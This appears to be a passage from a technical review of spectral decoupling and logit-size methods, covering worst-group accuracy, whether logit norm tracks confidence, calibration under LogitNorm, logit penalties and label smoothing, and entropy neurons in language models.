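| σ-stitch | 81.1 | 76.7 | 75.9 | 74.5 | 67.8 | 66.0 |
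| JTT | 75.2 | 53.3 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 69.9 | 53.4 |
| CNC | 81.1 | 67.8 | 68.0 | 60.0 | 68.8 | 61.4 |

Without group labels, SD beat ERM by 12.8 points on CelebA, 9.6 on Waterbirds and 7.1 on CivilComments. Each of the two-stage methods did worse than ERM on at least one dataset. They also took longer to train than SD, which took about as long as ERM.

The four logit-limiting losses performed similarly, and none was best everywhere. This supports Puli and colleagues' explanation that giving all examples similar signed logits helps. If the exact cancellation in the theory of gradient starvation were essential, the squared penalty should have done clearly better than the other losses, because the cancellation depends on the square.

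However, Puli and colleagues gave all four losses separate settings for each class because the classes were unequal in size, but made no such adjustment for ERM. Some of the losses' advantage over ERM could therefore come from class balance, as on CelebA. Puli and colleagues suggest a comparison on subsampled data as future work.

The validation data matter too. In the standard version of Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds within each bird type in the validation set, so relying on the background lowers a network's average accuracy there, which can be measured without group labels. CelebA's validation set is not balanced this way, and only 182 of its 19,867 images show blond men. When Puli and colleagues stopped using group labels, SD's worst-group accuracy fell by 11 points on CelebA but by only about 2 on Waterbirds.

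Choosing a model by ordinary average accuracy could remove the benefit. In the original CelebA experiment, SD raised worst-group accuracy by 43 points but lowered average accuracy by 3, so anyone selecting by average accuracy would have kept the ERM network. Averaging accuracy over classes reduces this problem when the disadvantaged group belongs to a rare class. It doesn't help on Colored MNIST, where the classes are about equal in size and colour predicts the label better than digit shape does in the training environments.

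The 2026 whitening experiments by Holstege and colleagues are a stricter test because the classes were balanced for all the image classifiers and the validation data also contained the spurious correlation. The researchers fitted linear probes and chose the weight decay by class-balanced validation accuracy. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over unprocessed features and by 23.6 points over standardised features. Scaling each feature separately was therefore worse than leaving the features unprocessed. The improvement on CelebA was also significant.

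These results suggest that plain SD could help in the last layer without group labels. But the evidence is indirect, because Holstege and colleagues whitened with a shrinkage estimate of the covariance, and SD normally acts on the whole network while the network learns its features.

Whitening added less to methods that already address spurious features. On Waterbirds, it improved Deep Feature Reweighting, which refits the last layer on group-balanced data, and Automatic Feature Reweighting, which weights examples according to an ordinary network's predictions. On CelebA, it did not significantly raise worst-group accuracy for either method. Holstege and colleagues attribute this to the methods having already moved the classifier away from the largest features.

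On MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs in which negation words suggest a contradiction, whitening did not significantly improve worst-group accuracy even over unprocessed features, although the classifier shifted towards directions with less variance. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a "simple" feature in the sense of having large variance, and that a classifier may need it to judge how two sentences relate.

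## When a larger logit norm means higher confidence, and when it does not

Spectral decoupling limits the size of a network's logits, and the usual explanation of why this helps assumes that it also limits the network's confidence. The argument for equating the two runs as follows:

1. Multiplying a logit vector by a number above 1 raises the top probability.
2. Training keeps scaling the logits up.
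3. So the logit norm measures how confident the network is.

Wei and colleagues make the first two points to explain overconfidence, and they write that large norms "directly translate into overconfident softmax scores". The conclusion in step 3 goes further than they prove. Their points cover multiples of a single logit vector and the growth of one network's logit norms during training. A measure of confidence has to work across different inputs to the same network, whose logit vectors usually point in different directions.

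### What scaling does and does not show

As a logit vector grows in a fixed direction, the log of the top probability rises at a rate equal to the largest logit minus the probability-weighted average of the logits. This rate is never negative, because an average can't exceed the largest value, but it can be close to zero. For example, the logits (10, 10, 0) give two classes a probability of almost exactly 0.5 each, and scaling the logits can't raise either probability above 0.5.

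Scaling all logits by the same factor can also change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. The logits (4, 3, −10) give a confidence of 0.731, and (4, 2.5, 2.5) give 0.691. Doubling both vectors raises these values to 0.881 and 0.909, so the order reverses. The first vector has about twice the norm of the second both before and after doubling.

Logit growth during training doesn't help to compare inputs either. If training tripled every logit vector, confidence would rise on every input, but the ranking of inputs by norm would not change. Growth can explain why a network becomes overconfident in general, but it gives no reason to expect the inputs with the largest norms to have the highest confidence.

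### One logit, where the two agree exactly

With a single binary logit z, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−|z|)). It depends only on the logit's norm, |z|, and always rises with it, so ranking inputs by norm or by confidence gives the same order. The theory in *Gradient Starvation* uses this setting, so its penalty on the squared logit is also a penalty on confidence.

The logit norm no longer determines confidence if a two-class network has a separate logit for each class, because only the difference between the two logits affects the probabilities. The logits (5, 5) have a norm of 7.1 and a confidence of 0.5, while (1, −1) have a norm of 1.4 and a confidence of 0.88.

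### Several classes

With three classes, compare these vectors:

- (10, 10, 0) has a norm of 14.1 and a top probability of 0.50.
- (3, −1.5, −1.5) has a norm of 3.7 and a top probability of 0.98.
- (13, 8.5, 8.5) has a norm of 17.7 and a top probability of 0.98.

The last vector is the middle one with 10 added to each entry. As in the earlier z-loss example, this shift leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it almost quintuples the norm.

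Centring, or subtracting the mean logit from every entry, removes this ambiguity. The squared norm of the original vector equals the squared norm of the centred vector plus the number of classes times the squared mean. For (13, 8.5, 8.5), that is 13.5 + 3 × 100 = 313.5. Centring turns the last vector back into the middle one, and with two classes it restores the exact match between norm and confidence.

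Cattelan and Silva point out that one can recover the centred logits from the probabilities alone, by taking the logarithm of each probability and subtracting the mean of those logarithms. The raw norm therefore adds only the mean logit, which does not affect cross-entropy. The mean might still differ between familiar and foreign inputs in some network, but nothing in the loss requires it to.

An ordinary classifier may have less of a problem with shifts than the example suggests. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label, so its entries sum to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the sum of the last layer's weight vectors at its initial value, and adding weight decay shrinks it. Spectral decoupling also pulls the mean logit towards zero on the training inputs, because its penalty includes the square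 of that mean.

Even after centring, confidence depends on the direction of the logit vector as well as its norm. The vector (10, 10, 0) becomes (3.33, 3.33, −6.67), whose norm of 8.2 is more than twice that of the much more confident (3, −1.5, −1.5). The norm can be large because one logit is far above the rest or because one is far below them.

For a given centred norm r and K classes, confidence is highest when all the other classes are tied, and it is then

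1/(1 + (K − 1)e^(−r√(K/(K − 1))))

It is lowest when all but one class are tied at the top. With a centred norm of 4, the limits are:

| Classes | Lowest confidence | Highest confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 0.498 | 0.985 |
| 10 | 0.111 | 0.883 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.052 |

A small logit norm on an input thus caps the confidence there, but with more than two classes, a large norm doesn't guarantee high confidence. The cap may be enough for a penalty, but measuring confidence by the norm requires that guarantee. The table also shows that norms aren't comparable between tasks with different numbers of classes. A confidence of 0.9 requires a centred norm of at least 2.4 with three classes and at least 9.1 with a thousand.

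### Other scores computed from the logits

Several other common scores are computed from the same logit vector. One is the log-partition, the log of the sum of the logits' exponentials. It equals, up to sign, the energy score, which Wei and colleagues list among the popular scores for OOD detection.

| Score | (10, 10, 0) | (3, −1.5, −1.5) | (13, 8.5, 8.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit norm | 14.1 | 3.7 | 17.7 |
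| Centred norm | 8.2 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Largest logit | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Log-partition | 10.7 | 3.0 | 13.0 |
| Gap between the top two logits | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Entropy (lower means more confident) | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The largest logit and the log-partition have the same two faults as the norm in this example. They rank the tied vector above the decisive one, and they change under a shift. The log-partition always lies between the largest logit and that logit plus log K, so with few classes the two scores are nearly interchangeable. Their difference is what matters for confidence, because the maximum softmax probability is e raised to the largest logit minus the log-partition. (The z-loss pulls the log-partition towards zero, which leaves less variation in it to use as a score.)

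The gap between the top two logits stays the same when a constant is added to every logit, and it is zero when the top two classes tie, but it doesn't account for the remaining classes. A gap of 4.5 means a confidence between 0.978 and 0.989 with three classes, but between 0.083 and 0.989 with a thousand, because the other 998 classes can together hold most of the probability.

Entropy uses the whole distribution, so it can distinguish cases with the same top probability. The probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) have an entropy of 0.69, and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have an entropy of 1.04. Which should count as less confident depends on the purpose. If the aim is only to predict whether the top answer is right, and the probabilities are accurate, the two cases are equally uncertain.

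Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number. This can't change how inputs rank by largest logit or by gap, as Cattelan and Silva note, but it can change how they rank by maximum softmax probability, as in the doubling example above.

Cattelan and Silva also test a score that does away with size altogether. They centre the logits, divide them by their norm and take the largest entry. With the Euclidean norm, the decisive vector scores 0.82 and the tied one 0.41, and multiplying either by any positive number changes nothing. (They also tune which norm to divide by.)

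### Far from the training data

In a large family of networks, a large logit norm is not a reliable sign that an input is familiar. This follows from a result that Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU is a unit that outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Networks built from ReLUs, linear layers and the usual kinds of pooling divide the input space into finitely many regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

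Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers moves it away from the origin in a straight line. Eventually it enters a region that it never leaves, where each logit changes at its own constant rate. The gap between the logit with the highest rate and the others then grows without limit, so the confidence approaches 1 for almost every direction.

Suppose, for example, that the logits at distance d are 0.3d, 2 + 0.1d and 1 − 0.2d:

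| Distance | Logits | Norm | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.3, 2.1, 0.8) | 2.3 | 0.70 |
| 10 | (3, 3, −1) | 4.4 | 0.50 |
| 50 | (15, 7, −9) | 18.8 | 0.9997 |

Between distances 1 and 10, the logit norm rises while the confidence falls. Beyond 10, both rise, even though the input looks less and less like the training data.

The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical slopes in any region. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates this assumption. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because dividing the logits by a constant only postpones the point at which the confidence gets close to 1. Spectral decoupling doesn't seem likely to help either, because it penalises the logits on training inputs, which does not force the slopes to vanish in the outer regions.

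This behaviour comes from the architecture, not from classification itself. Hein and colleagues contrast it with radial basis function networks, whose logits are weighted sums of bumps centred on the training points. Far from all of those points, the logits go to zero and the classes become equally likely, so a tiny logit norm is a sign of an unfamiliar input. With ten classes, bumps of the form e^(−distance²), and bump weights that differ between any two classes by at most 10 in total, their bound guarantees that every probability is within 0.01 of 0.1 once the nearest training point is at least 2.2 away.

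Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so no image can be arbitrarily far from the training data, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their ReLU theorem doesn't directly apply to images. It therefore doesn't predict that a photograph of an unknown object will have a larger logit norm than a photograph of a familiar one. It does rule out a general guarantee that unfamiliar inputs have smaller norms. To reduce overconfidence, Hein and colleagues also trained on noise images, including noise altered to make the network as confident as possible, and pushed the class probabilities on those images towards equality. They report that this lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated image datasets, with a similar test error on the original task.

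### How language models set the scale of their logits

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and has one logit for each token in its vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 50,257. With so many logits, the norm depends mostly on tokens that each have almost no chance of being chosen. Suppose 50,000 logits follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and one more token has a logit of 10. Raising that logit to 20 increases the token's probability from about 6% to 99.9%, but increases the norm only from 447.3 to 447.7.

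The architecture also separates the scale of the logits from the size of the network's internal activations. A normalisation step, usually LayerNorm or a similar method, divides the last layer's hidden vector by a measure of its size, and the unembedding matrix then converts the result into logits. Doubling the hidden vector therefore leaves every logit the same. The learned weights applied after the division set a common scale for all inputs.

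A model can still shrink its logits on particular inputs by lengthening the hidden vector in directions that the unembedding matrix ignores. This has no direct effect on the logits, but it increases the divisor. For example, adding an ignored part √3 times as long as the rest doubles the vector's length and halves every logit. Logits of (3, −1.5, −1.5) would become (1.5, −0.75, −0.75), and the confidence would drop from 0.98 to 0.83.

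Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons that do this. They searched the final layer for neurons with large output weights but little direct effect on the relative sizes of the logits. Weight decay should shrink weights that serve no purpose, so the size of these weights suggested an indirect role. In the smallest GPT-2, the unembedding matrix has 768 singular values, which drop to almost zero around number 755. These "entropy neurons" write almost entirely into the dozen or so directions with near-zero singular values.

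To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average over 25,600 tokens of text, once with the LayerNorm divisor free to change and once with it held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, fixing the divisor did not significantly change the effect on the loss. For six entropy neurons, it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They found entropy neurons in several model families, up to a LLaMA2 model with 7 billion parameters.

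This is close to the ideal case for the claim that a larger logit norm means higher confidence, because the direction of the logits hardly changes. But Stolfo and colleagues also describe "token frequency neurons" in the same models, which adjust confidence by moving the predictions towards or away from the tokens' overall frequencies. That changes the direction of the logits, so confidence can change without a matching change in norm.

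A later experiment supports the role of LayerNorm. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the varying divisor in GPT-2 models with a constant and retrained them briefly. After this change, averaging out the three strongest entropy neurons in the medium-sized model no longer affected the loss. The model also became more confident, with the mean entropy of its predictions falling from 2.86 to 2.53. Its calibration error rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first error as 0.0019, but gives its interval as 0.018 to 0.020.) Baroni and colleagues suspect that losing these neurons' effect explains only part of the overconfidence.

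Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, ran a different test on Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. They deleted the smallest 5%, 10% or 15% of the unembedding matrix's singular values, and calibration got slightly better in some cases and slightly worse in others. This isn't evidence against entropy neurons, because the deletion doesn't change the hidden vector. The neurons can still lengthen it and shrink the logits.

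Their analysis by layer found that Phi-2's accuracy on multiple-choice questions levelled off around layer 26, while its calibration got worse until about layer 28 and then improved up to the last layer. They also found a direction that doesn't line up with the ignored directions and that improves calibration when added to the hidden vector, though only in Phi-2 and not in Mistral or LLaMA-2. So entropy neurons in the last layer are probably not the only mechanism.

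Entropy neurons also don't act purely by scaling the logits. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models a false statement, such as that Paris is the capital of Italy, and asked them to complete the same sentence again. In Phi-1.5, they replaced the activations of 12 entropy neurons with their averages. Of the answers that had matched neither the false statement nor the model's own knowledge, 2.5% switched to the false statement, compared with 0.3% for random sets of neurons. The models always gave their top-ranked token, which pure scaling can't change, so the neurons must also have affected the direction of the logits a little. Tighidet and colleagues also report that entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B have smaller output weights than other neurons, so large weights don't always identify them.

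Smaller logits don't always mean the next token is hard to predict. Stolfo and colleagues describe one of the strongest entropy neurons in the smallest GPT-2 as a hedge that slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents a large loss when it is confidently wrong. The neuron is still active when a passage repeats and the next token is easy to predict, and holding its activation at its earlier average in that case cut the entropy by up to 70%.

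*INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect when models answer questions from documents supplied with the prompt. Attention heads that copy from the documents support correct answers and lower the entropy, but they also activate entropy neurons, which raise it. Kuleshova and colleagues argue that correct, well-grounded answers can therefore look uncertain.

Entropy neurons may also explain little of how confidence changes after pretraining. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares base models with versions trained further and finds largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights. It concludes that these neurons can't explain the differences in confidence, which is a little too strong, because neurons with the same weights could still be more active in one model than in the other.

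The normalisation step makes the length of a hidden vector a poor measure of the length of the logit vector, and one can even grow as the other shrinks. In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied four models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and found that predictions tended to be less confident when late hidden vectors were longer, with rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.67 between the vectors' norm and the entropy of the output. They interpret the norm as a sign of intense reasoning, since high entropy often occurs at steps where several continuations compete. But extra length in directions that the unembedding matrix ignores would produce the same correlation.

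## Does logit size track calibrated confidence?

When researchers first found that modern networks were badly calibrated, the error was mostly in the overall scale of the logits. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a small network from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy, and its ECE was 4.9%. The ResNet was more accurate but had an ECE of 16.5%. Calibration got worse as networks became deeper or wider, and improved with stronger weight decay, even well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved the cause.

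Vector scaling is an alternative to temperature scaling that fits a separate factor for each class instead of a single number. The extra factors brought almost no benefit because they came out nearly equal. The logits in such a network were therefore all too large by approximately the same factor.

This supports the claim that a network will be overconfident as a whole if its logits are too large on average. But it doesn't show that smaller logits are always better, and by 2024 underconfidence had become a problem too. Cattelan and Silva tested 84 published ImageNet classifiers, whose average ECE was 13.1% before temperature scaling and 3.0% after. The classifiers whose confidence scores were worst at separating correct predictions from wrong ones tended to be underconfident.

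### How small logits cause underconfidence

The most extreme case comes from LogitNorm, the training method that Wei and colleagues proposed. It divides each logit vector f by its own norm and by a constant τ before computing the loss:

loss = cross-entropy of f / (τ‖f‖)

The logit vector that enters the loss always has length 1/τ, which is 25 at the CIFAR-10 setting of τ = 0.04. Doubling the raw logits leaves the loss unchanged, so training can lower the loss only by changing their direction. The length matters because a short vector limits how high the confidence can be. With τ = 1 and ten classes, the highest possible confidence during training would be 24%.

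After training, the network goes back to ordinary softmax on the raw logits. The table gives the ECE in per cent:

| Training | CIFAR-10, before temperature scaling | CIFAR-10, after | CIFAR-100, before | CIFAR-100, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 3.20 | 0.66 | 11.69 | 2.18 |
| LogitNorm | 66.95 | 0.41 | 70.45 | 1.67 |

The network with an ECE of 67% on CIFAR-10 classified 94.7% of test images correctly, about as many as the cross-entropy network did, but its probabilities were far too low. Its average logit norm was 1.48, and with ten classes a logit vector of that length allows a confidence of at most 35%. If the network was underconfident throughout, its average confidence was its accuracy minus its ECE, or about 28%. On CIFAR-100 the same subtraction gives about 5%, for a network that was right about three quarters of the time.

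A temperature below 1 corrects this by enlarging the logits. For example, multiplying a vector of length 1.48 by 3.3 raises the highest possible confidence from 0.35 to 0.95. After the correction, the LogitNorm network was slightly better calibrated than the cross-entropy network on both datasets. So the raw size of its logits was almost useless for judging how often it was right, but the differences in its logits between inputs were still informative.

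Unlike LogitNorm, SD fixes the scale of the logits, but that scale depends on λ, not on accuracy on new inputs. A ten-class network trained with λ = 0.01 has a target confidence of 0.953. If it also reached that confidence on new inputs, it would be a little underconfident at 98% accuracy and badly overconfident at 70%.

### Can a penalised network still be calibrated afterwards?

Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, measured calibration under a close relative of SD. Their penalty is α times the sum of the absolute values of the logits, known as the L1 norm. They also tested label smoothing. Each cell below gives the ECE in per cent before and after temperature scaling, averaged over five runs. (20 Newsgroups is a collection of online posts sorted by topic, and SVHN is the set of house-number photographs mentioned earlier.)

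| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | L1 penalty on logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.03 → 0.72 | 1.84 → 1.35 | 1.85 → 1.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43 → 0.95 | 2.72 → 2.54 | 2.93 → 2.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53 → 1.35 | 2.27 → 1.37 | 8.07 → 3.92 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.82 → 3.11 | 5.85 → 5.22 | 13.31 → 2.71 |

Before temperature scaling, the L1 penalty and label smoothing both beat plain cross-entropy on every dataset. After scaling, cross-entropy beat the L1 penalty on three of the four datasets and label smoothing on all four, though only narrowly on CIFAR-100.

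The fitted temperatures help explain the reversal. On CIFAR-10, the cross-entropy network needed a temperature of 2.51, so its logits were far too large, and shrinking them removed most of the calibration error. The L1 network's best temperature was 0.95. Its average confidence was already about right, and dividing all its logits by the same number could not remove the remaining error. Even after scaling, the L1 and label-smoothing networks were overconfident on the inputs they were least sure about.

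Wang and colleagues conclude that these methods match average confidence to average accuracy but lose information about which inputs are hard. They also tested inverse focal loss, which works in the opposite direction. It made networks more overconfident before scaling but, in some cases, better calibrated afterward.

In this comparison, Wang and colleagues chose each penalty's strength by its ECE on the test data before temperature scaling. This makes the penalties look better than they should before scaling, and it may make them look worse afterward, since temperature scaling might have improved calibration more with a weaker penalty.

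The formula also implies that a penalty mainly sets the average level of confidence. For a network that can fit every training example freely, cross-entropy plus the L1 penalty is lowest when the confidence is exactly 1 − α. The value chosen for CIFAR-100 was α = 0.01, which implies a training confidence of 0.99, but the network classified only 63% of test images correctly. A stronger penalty might have brought confidence closer to accuracy, but training failed on that dataset at α = 0.05 and above. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, the best penalty strength fell as the training set grew and accuracy rose, as expected if the penalty matches average confidence to overall accuracy. *h-calibration* (2025) argues that methods of this kind still lack convincing theoretical guarantees, such as a direct link to the measures of miscalibration.

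The argument should extend to SD in one respect, because SD gives an easy photograph and a hard one the same confidence if the network can fit both. But the differences that matter are those between logits on new inputs, which clustered less tightly in the linear experiments of Beck and colleagues. In those experiments, changing the strength of the penalty mainly rescales all the logits by a common factor, which temperature scaling can undo exactly. A poor choice of λ might therefore do little lasting damage to a linear classifier's calibration. The L1 results don't settle whether the same is true of a deep network.

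Small logits can't be the whole explanation. LogitNorm produced very small logits and improved calibration after temperature scaling, while the L1 penalty mostly made it worse. This may be because the L1 penalty and SD give every training example a target logit size, whereas LogitNorm leaves the raw size free to vary with the input.

### Telling familiar inputs from foreign ones

That freedom makes a large difference in OOD detection. Wei and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested whether softmax confidence could separate its test images from six foreign collections, including house numbers, textures and scenes. They also tried the obvious alternative to LogitNorm, which is to add a penalty on the logit norm:

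| Training | Mean norm, CIFAR-10 | Mean norm, house numbers | Ratio | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | 1.2 | 49.5% | 0.916 |
| Logit penalty | 1.90 | 1.74 | 1.1 | 57.6% | 0.733 |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 3.0 | 15.7% | 0.969 |

The last two columns are averages over all six foreign collections.

The penalty and LogitNorm both shrank the logits on familiar images to a similar size. But the penalty shrank them by almost as much on unfamiliar images, and detection of those images was worse than with plain cross-entropy. Under LogitNorm, the norm on house numbers was a third of the norm on CIFAR-10. With ten classes, a logit vector of length 0.49 allows a confidence of at most 0.16, barely above the 0.10 of a random guess. In the example near the start, an ordinary network gave a confidence of 1.0 to both a CIFAR-10 image and a house number. The LogitNorm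 network gave them 0.66 and 0.14.

The penalty's failure is easier to explain than LogitNorm's success. The penalty lowers the logits on training images, and the same weights then produce lower logits on all other inputs. It doesn't reward a difference between familiar and foreign inputs. LogitNorm's loss doesn't directly reward longer logit vectors on familiar images either, because the loss doesn't depend on the vectors' raw length. The useful gap in norms still emerges during training, and Wei and colleagues demonstrate it but don't derive it.

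Two differences limit what this comparison implies for SD. First, Wei and colleagues penalised the logit norm, λ‖f‖, whereas SD penalises its square. The gradient of the unsquared penalty is equally strong however small the logits are, so it can keep an untrained network's logits near zero, where all classes get nearly equal probabilities. This may explain their trouble with optimisation and why training sometimes failed to converge when λ was too large. The L1 penalty has the same property and failed in a similar way. The gradient of SD's penalty shrinks as the logits approach zero, so SD should be less prone to this problem.

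The penalty was also very strong. If a ten-class network fits every training example freely, SD would need a λ of about 0.30 to bring the norm down to 1.90, whereas λ = 0.01 would give a norm of about 4.9. A milder squared penalty might therefore do less harm to OOD detection, although the formula still gives no reason to expect it to help.

LogitNorm's advantage varies by dataset. On CIFAR-100 it cut the average FPR95 from 79.8% to 58.5%, but only from 81.1% to 80.2% for photographs of places.

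The same experiments contain some evidence in favour of raw logit size. For the ordinary cross-entropy network, Wei and colleagues tried the energy score, which keeps the overall level of the logits that softmax removes. Replacing softmax confidence with this score lowered the average FPR95 from 49.5% to 26.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.8% to 70.9% on CIFAR-100 without retraining, so the level of the logits in these networks did help distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. After LogitNorm training, softmax confidence did better than the energy score on CIFAR-10, with an FPR95 of 15.7% compared with 19.1%.

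### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A score that distinguishes photographs of animals from photographs of house numbers may not distinguish a cat the network classifies correctly from a dog it misclassifies as a cat. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report that most confidence estimation methods, including popular ones for calibration and out-of-distribution detection, make it harder to detect misclassified inputs.

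Cattelan and Silva initially hypothesised that if overfitting has made a network overconfident in some regions of its input space, a high logit norm on a new input should be a warning sign. Dividing the logits by their norm would then lower the confidence scores of these inputs and so improve the ranking. They tested this on the 84 ImageNet classifiers, using the largest normalised logit as the confidence score.

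The normalisation often worked, but the hypothesis was wrong. The AUROC figures below are for the two classifiers they examined most closely. They chose EfficientNet-V2-XL because its confidence score was the worst of those tested in earlier work, and VGG16 because it is an older, less accurate network with a good confidence score.

| Confidence score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest logit, unmodified | 0.635 | 0.788 |
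| Maximum softmax probability | 0.773 | 0.866 |
| Gap between the top two logits | 0.860 | 0.848 |
| Largest logit after normalisation | 0.874 | 0.855 |

The unmodified largest logit was the worst score for both, and it didn't noticeably improve on softmax confidence for any of the 84 classifiers. It was still better than chance, so larger logits did go with right answers to some extent, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicted.

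EfficientNet-V2-XL is much more accurate than VGG16 (85.6% against 71.6%), but its confidence was much worse at identifying its errors. No threshold on softmax confidence could bring its error rate down to 2%, however many inputs it rejected. With the normalised score, it reached 2% while classifying 55.3% of inputs.

Normalisation or a similar adjustment clearly improved 58 of the 84 classifiers. For the other 26, including VGG16, softmax confidence was already as good as anything tested. Classifiers that were often extremely confident tended to be among those 26. The ones that benefited were less confident, so Cattelan and Silva conclude that underconfidence may be the real problem for ranking.

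They point to one form of underconfidence in particular, where a network gives too much probability to classes that aren't serious candidates. In EfficientNet-B3, a smaller relative of the same network, the classes ranked 100th and lower together had about twice the softmax weight of the runner-up. An invented example with a thousand classes shows how this can spoil a ranking:

| Input | Top logit | Second logit | Other 998 logits | Confidence | Confidence at T = 0.5 |
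|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 0.5 each | 0.64 | 0.9997 |
| B | 8 | 7 | −2 each | 0.71 | 0.88 |

On input A, no other logit is close to the largest, but hundreds of classes with negligible individual probabilities add up to a third of the total. Softmax confidence is therefore lower on A than on B, where the top two logits are fairly close. Lowering the temperature reverses the order because it shrinks the combined probability of the classes with small logits.

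Normalisation does something similar, and it works best when the norm emphasises the largest logits. Cattelan and Silva replaced the Euclidean norm, which squares each logit, with norms that raise each logit to a higher power p. On average, p = 5 gave more than four times the improvement of p = 2. Dividing by the Euclidean norm therefore helped relatively little, and the gain came mostly from giving the smallest logits less weight.

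Different temperatures were best for ranking and for calibration. Choosing the temperature in the usual way cut the average ECE to 3.0%. Choosing it to improve the ranking instead left the ECE at 10.4%, but improved the ranking more than 1.5 times as much.

### Why label smoothing harms the ranking

Cattelan and Silva suspected that the underconfidence came from techniques that soften the training labels. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) tested one such technique, label smoothing, in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*. They trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, and a third network to label every pixel in street scenes, changing only the strength of smoothing between runs. Smoothing sometimes improved accuracy, but it consistently made the ranking worse, and stronger smoothing worsened it more. When they required an error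 rate of 1% on ImageNet, the smoothed networks could answer almost no inputs.

This is surprising at first because label smoothing lowers the target confidence for every input in the same way. If a network learned these targets perfectly, the order of the inputs would stay the same. Xia and colleagues' explanation depends on networks fitting some inputs better than others.

With smoothing strength ε and K classes, compare the gradient on the largest logit with the gradient under ordinary cross-entropy. The difference is

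ε × (probability that the prediction is right) − ε/K

A positive value pushes the logit down. For ε = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the push is 0.095 for a prediction with a 95% chance of being right and 0.030 for one with a 30% chance. If a network is equally confident in both, smoothing pushes down the top logit of the likelier prediction about three times as hard, so the less likely one rises in the ranking.

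As expected, among predictions with the same softmax confidence, the ResNet-50 trained with label smoothing had larger top logits on its errors than on its correct answers. With plain cross-entropy, the top logits were about the same size for both.

This partly supports the hypothesis that Cattelan and Silva rejected. Over all predictions, a large logit is not a sign of error. But when a network trained with label smoothing makes two predictions with equal confidence, the one with the larger top logit is more likely to be wrong. This also explains why normalisation helps some networks and not others. Xia and colleagues show that, for positive logits, adding the same amount to all of them lowers the normalised score but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. At the same confidence, a higher top logit therefore tends to mean a lower normalised score, which corrects the ranking in networks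 trained with label smoothing. Networks trained with cross-entropy do not show this pattern, and normalisation made little difference to them.

The harm grew when the inputs were less familiar. Xia and colleagues mixed ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same classes and kept only the most confident tenth of each network's predictions, about 9,100 in all:

| Training | Errors among accepted photographs | Errors among accepted sketches | Total errors |
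|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.2% | 6.4% | 168 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 2.3% | 17.8% | 470 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.3 | 3.8% | 27.4% | 905 |

The smoothed networks also accepted more sketches: 1,666 with ε = 0.1 and 2,362 with ε = 0.3, compared with 1,148 for cross-entropy.

The gradient argument doesn't carry over directly to SD. SD adds λ times the logit to the gradient whatever the true class is, so right and wrong predictions with the same logits get the same extra term. By this reasoning, SD should do less harm to the ranking.

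SD could still do some harm in another way. Under cross-entropy, easy training examples can reach much larger signed logits than hard ones, and SD removes much of that difference by pulling them all toward one target. If the same compression occurred on new inputs, small random variations could more easily rank a wrong answer above a right one in confidence. Measuring both AUROC and ECE for networks trained with several values of λ would show whether this happens.

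### Raw logits in language models

Some methods for estimating uncertainty in language models, such as LogTokU and Semantic Energy, start from raw logits on the grounds that softmax discards evidence. For example, the logits (2, 1, −1) and (12, 11, 9) give identical probabilities, but these methods would treat the second set as stronger evidence.

Softmax discards only the amount that all the logits share and, as explained earlier, the loss doesn't require that amount to carry information. The energy score's results on foreign images suggest that it may do so anyway, but those results are about recognising unfamiliar inputs. The results from image classifiers are less encouraging for recognising errors. Xia and colleagues found that, at equal softmax confidence, the top logit was almost useless for predicting errors in a network trained with cross-entropy, and that a higher top logit went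 with more errors in one trained with label smoothing.

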